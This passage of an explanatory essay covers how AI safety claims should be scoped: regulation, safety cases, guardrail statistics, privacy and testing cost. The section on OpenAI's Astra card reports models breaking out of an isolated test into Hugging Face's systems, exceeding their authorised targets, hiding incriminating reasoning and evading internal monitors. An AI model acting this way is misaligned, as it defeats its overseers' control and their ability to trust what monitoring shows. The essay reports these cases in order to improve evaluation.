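The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mark exams or sort emergency calls. Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. So a provider that expects teenagers to use a high-risk system can't ignore them by declaring that it is for adults.

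Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing and, when appropriate, its performance for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used. These instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a hospital, rather than to the people it assesses.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). General-purpose chatbots are mostly outside the high-risk category, but a recruitment tool built on one could fall within it.

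### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gives a dangerous reply in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations (0.1%) with adults in crisis. It tested the chatbot in 5,000 simulated conversations, and a grader found no dangerous replies. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate. The developer must also account for the grader's mistakes and for differences between simulated and real conversations. If the grader misses a fifth of the dangerous conversations, the bound rises to 0.075%, which is still below the claimed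 limit. If dangerous replies are also twice as common in real conversations, the bound rises to 0.15%, which is too high to support the claim.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) similarly distinguishes proving a guarantee under stated assumptions from justifying reliance on it in an application. The argument is usually the most important part of that justification, and the part most often missing from published test scores.

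*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a worked example for safeguards against misuse. In it, a developer measures how much effort testers need to get past the safeguards, then uses this to estimate how much misuse the safeguards would prevent.

OpenAI is still working towards safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star". The company wanted to require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued. It doubted that these documents could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they become more capable.

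In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The reviews assess both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. An internal advisory group can check the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Outside groups test the most capable models, but OpenAI decides whether to proceed, whereas a British offshore operator needs the regulator to accept its safety case.

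A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades.

### OpenAI's revision of the Astra card

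OpenAI warned against a similar inference when it revised the alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra system card on 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the card. That section covers whether the model acts as its developer and users intend. OpenAI wrote in the change log that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider the results together with the failures that remain, signs that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring.

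Astra's launch announcement includes a result that needs this caution. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would exceed its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, while Astra did so in 0%. If the test had 50 independent cases, the rule of three would put the upper bound on Astra's true rate in similar cases at 6%. With 5,000 cases, the bound would be 0.06%. Whatever the number of cases, the rate could be higher for a different kind of task.

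OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade internal monitors when researchers tell it to try. So when those monitors find no problems, that is weaker evidence that Astra behaved safely than it would have been for Sol.

The revision is a useful correction, but it would apply equally well to almost any test of any model. A bank or a hospital could not use it to tell whether the results hold in its own setting.

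### Better safeguards and safer systems

Even a large, representative test of a safeguard may give little information about the system around it. In September 2026, Wu, Zhang and Yu argued that better safeguard scores don't establish that a system is safer.

A made-up example shows how a better score can accompany more harm. A company sends 1,000 harmful requests to its chatbot. Without a filter, the model would refuse 900 and answer 100. The company then compares two filters that each block some of the requests.

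| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 1,000 | 800 | 900 |
| Blocked among the 100 that the model would answer | 80 | 50 |
| Harmful replies that reach the user | 20 | 50 |

The new filter scores better, but the system that uses it gives more than twice as many harmful replies, because most of the requests the filter blocks are ones the model would have refused anyway.

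*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines what share of the refusals credited to a guardrail the guardrail actually causes. The percentages in the title refer to that share. The study is presented as part of a line of research that found the reported benefits of many defences to be artefacts of measurement. Most of the earlier research attributed these artefacts to weak attacks, so the remedy was to use stronger ones. Stronger attacks alone won't show which refusals would have happened without the guardrail, so a developer also has to test the system with the guardrail off.

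A better filter can also lead a company to take more risk. If the company trusts the filter enough to let an agent make payments, each remaining failure may do more harm. A safety claim should therefore describe the whole product and include the scores for individual safeguards as part of the evidence.

### What a claim has to state

A scoped claim should state eight things: its users, configuration, unit of counting, period, severity, attack budget, worst group tested and evidence.

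A safety claim should name the users it covers, the users it leaves out and the configuration it applies to. Users correspond to a drug's approved patients, and configuration to a car's driving conditions. The configuration includes the model version, system prompt, tools, filters and any settings that depend on the user. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more when OpenAI's systems flag a user as potentially high-risk, so the model can refuse one person's request and answer the same request from another.

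HSE's limits are per person per year, so they specify both a unit and a period. Changing the unit can alter a safety filter's score as well as a harm rate. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) re-examined TS-Guard, a safety filter for agents, using the F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous actions a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. TS-Guard's F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.719 when the study gave every interaction equal weight.

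The period includes both how long a user is exposed and the dates for which the results hold. A claim should also identify the version of the document it relies on. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

Severity levels should distinguish a cold or clumsy reply from one that could contribute to a death. HSE can use a single level because it counts only deaths, but developers need several because they grade replies.

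A safety claim should state the attack budget, what the attacker knows, and whether they can adapt. The budget matters for ordinary users too, since a child who rephrases a refused request is making another attempt. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) found that none of the papers it reviewed had tested a safeguard after users had a chance to adapt to it.

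The worst-off group tested is the closest equivalent to HSE's most exposed person, but an untested group could be worse off.

The evidence item should specify whether the data came from real conversations, simulations or deliberately hard prompts, how many there were and who graded them. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of automated graders in Chinese, stresses that a safety score depends on the grader as well as the tested model. It recommends reporting how many unsafe replies the grader catches, how often it flags safe ones as unsafe and how it handles disputed cases.

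A safety filter can also score well on a test by relying on a shortcut. In one dataset that *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* examined, a lookup based only on which tool an agent used had an F1 score of 0.901. The score fell to 0.495 on a subject area the study had held back. A company whose agent works in a new area should therefore ask whether the developer tested the filter on areas that weren't used to build it.

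### A published claim rewritten

Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 94% (±7) of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm on claude.ai. The table shows that claim rewritten with the eight items.

| Item | Scoped claim |
|---|---|
| Users | Simulated users discussing suicide and self-harm, played by Claude Opus 4.6; claude.ai is restricted to adults |
| Configuration | Fable 5.1 with a near-final claude.ai system prompt, without real-time monitoring |
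| Unit | A whole conversation, which fails after one inappropriate reply |
| Period | One conversation per result; published in September 2026, before Fable 5.2 |
| Severity | Any lapse, from a badly judged sentence to dangerous advice |
| Attack budget | Persistent steering within one conversation, with no allowance for starting again |
| Worst group tested | Can't be determined from the 94% |
| Evidence | About 47 conversations, judging by the margin of error; the failure rate could be roughly 2% to 17% |

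For the public, Anthropic could shorten this to two sentences. The model gave at least one inappropriate reply in about three of roughly 47 simulated conversations about self-harm. The test doesn't show how the model responds to teenagers, people who return every night, or users of other companies' products.

The rewritten claim is less impressive, but it is more useful to a company choosing a model. A company with its own system prompt can see that the 94% figure doesn't cover its product. The claim also plainly doesn't cover an attacker's chance of success over 200 conversations.

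A vulnerable user would most want to know how severe the failures were and what the results were for people like her. Anthropic could easily measure severity by having clinicians regrade the failed conversations. Measuring the failure rate for the group with the worst results would take more work. If the 47 conversations were divided among five groups, each would have about nine, and a group whose nine conversations were all appropriate could still have a true failure rate of up to 28%.

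Stating the scope of a safety claim would let customers judge in advance whether the company had tested for their situation. The company would still be responsible for each particular answer, as Air Canada's case shows.

### Noisy results for small groups

The most serious statistical objection is that the worst result in a long list is partly bad luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 groups with 100 conversations each, and the true failure rate is 5% in every group. The worst group will typically show about nine failures, almost twice the expected five. A newspaper might report that the model is unsafe for that group, but the next test would probably put a different group last.

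The developer can avoid this by choosing the groups in advance and retesting the worst one with new conversations. If the retest finds 50 failures in 1,000 conversations, the estimate is 5% with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The developer should publish this estimate rather than the original result, which was useful for choosing the group to retest.

A developer with too little data on a group for a reliable estimate can publish an interval and label the result as unestablished, as drug labels do for children. Leaving the group out would be worse, since readers would probably assume that the average applied to it.

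### Privacy

To report a failure rate for depressed users, a company has to work out which of its users are depressed. Publishing results for very small groups could also identify their members, for instance if a town has only one user in the group.

Much of the evidence can be gathered without publishing a profile of any user. Simulated users have no privacy to protect, and volunteers can agree to share their histories, as 1,252 people did for Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. For real traffic, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for "privacy-preserving denominators", such as the number of tasks an agent attempted, declined, passed to a person or had to reverse, along with how severe the failures were.

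A company can use differential privacy to protect the counts themselves, with as little noise as in the hospital example, if it counts each affected user once. If it counted bad replies instead, one heavy user could change the total by hundreds, so the company would have to add far more noise or limit how many replies it counted from each person.

The noise added to the statistics protects people from anyone who reads them, but the company still holds their conversations. Simulations and volunteers are therefore the better source of data on the most sensitive groups, even though they may resemble real users less closely.

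### Help to attackers

Publishing a model's weakest setting could direct attackers to it. If a developer announced that its model answers ten times as many weapons questions in Hindi as in English, some attackers would switch to Hindi.

Withholding the attack success rate for a model's worst language or tool mostly keeps it from the people who need it for defence. An attacker can try seven languages in a few minutes, while a company that serves Hindi speakers may not know it should check. Developers already publish how often attackers succeed within a given number of attempts without publishing the attacks, and they could do the same for the worst language or tool.

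The objection is stronger when a weakness is severe, easy to exploit and not yet fixed. A developer could then give the details to affected customers and outside auditors first, and publish them after fixing the weakness. The developer should still state in the public claim that it excludes a known weakness. Otherwise readers would assume the published average covers a setting that the developer knows is worse.

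### Cost

Testing every group in every configuration soon becomes a lot of work. Ten groups, four configurations and 3,000 conversations for each combination make 120,000 conversations. Models can simulate and grade them, but having people read them all, at ten minutes each, would take 20,000 hours. Reading a random 2% would take 400 hours, which a large developer could easily staff but a start-up might not be able to.

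The review of *Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* warns that teachers may become the final safety check for systems they didn't choose. It describes one study in which staff or researchers had to check all 180 books that an AI had written, and another in which a monitoring dashboard created more alerts than staff could answer.

Sharing evidence would reduce the testing each team has to do. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes that teams reuse rigorously tested controls and monitoring, and concentrate new checks on what differs in their own setting. In *AI Safety* (2026), Qinghua Lu and Yoshua Bengio call for common formats for evidence, so that organisations and countries can compare it. A small company could then use the developer's results for the bare model and test its own product only on the three groups most at risk. It would need 900 conversations, 300 per group. If it found no failures,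 it could estimate that the failure rate in each group was below about 1%.

A safety result can be reused for a changed deployment only if someone has shown which changes matter. The claude.ai prompt alone changed Fable 5.1's self-harm score by 34 points. The amount of testing should also depend on the possible harm. A tool that suggests recipe titles doesn't need to be tested on 900 crisis conversations, but a companion app for lonely people probably needs more than that.

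### Averages for tracking progress

Simple averages are precise, and they are easy to produce and to compare from month to month. A developer that wants to know whether a training change helped may learn more from one average over 100,000 conversations than from 50 noisy group results. Averages are also the right figures for estimating the total number of failures, which matters to a public health agency or an insurer.

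Average scores are less suitable for certifying that a product is safe. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that a system can beat another on any weighted average while doing worse on the quality that matters most. Suppose a test weights five qualities equally, including safety in a crisis. A model that scores 0 on safety and 1 on the other four averages 0.8, which beats a model that scores 0.7 on all five. The paper concludes that averages may be used to rank systems that have passed the essential requirements, but shouldn't be used to decide whether they pass.

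The two uses also differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake. A product team that distrusts a score can run a pilot to check it. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that when a score is used to certify a product that isn't ready, the consequences usually fall on people who had no part in the measurement. Regulators therefore need evidence that outsiders can compare and contest, and that companies can't easily game.

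An average harm rate can mislead even as a measure of progress if the mix of users changes. In this made-up example, a model's harm rate halves for every kind of user, but its average harm rate rises.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages from vulnerable users | 1% | 3% |
| Harm rate for vulnerable users | 2% | 1% |
| Harm rate for everyone else | 0.010% | 0.005% |
| Average harm rate | 0.030% | 0.035% |

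The usual correction is to recalculate the second year's average using the first year's mix of users, which gives 0.015%, half the original rate. The uncorrected 0.035% is still the right figure for counting that year's failures. To publish both, a developer has to measure each group of users separately.
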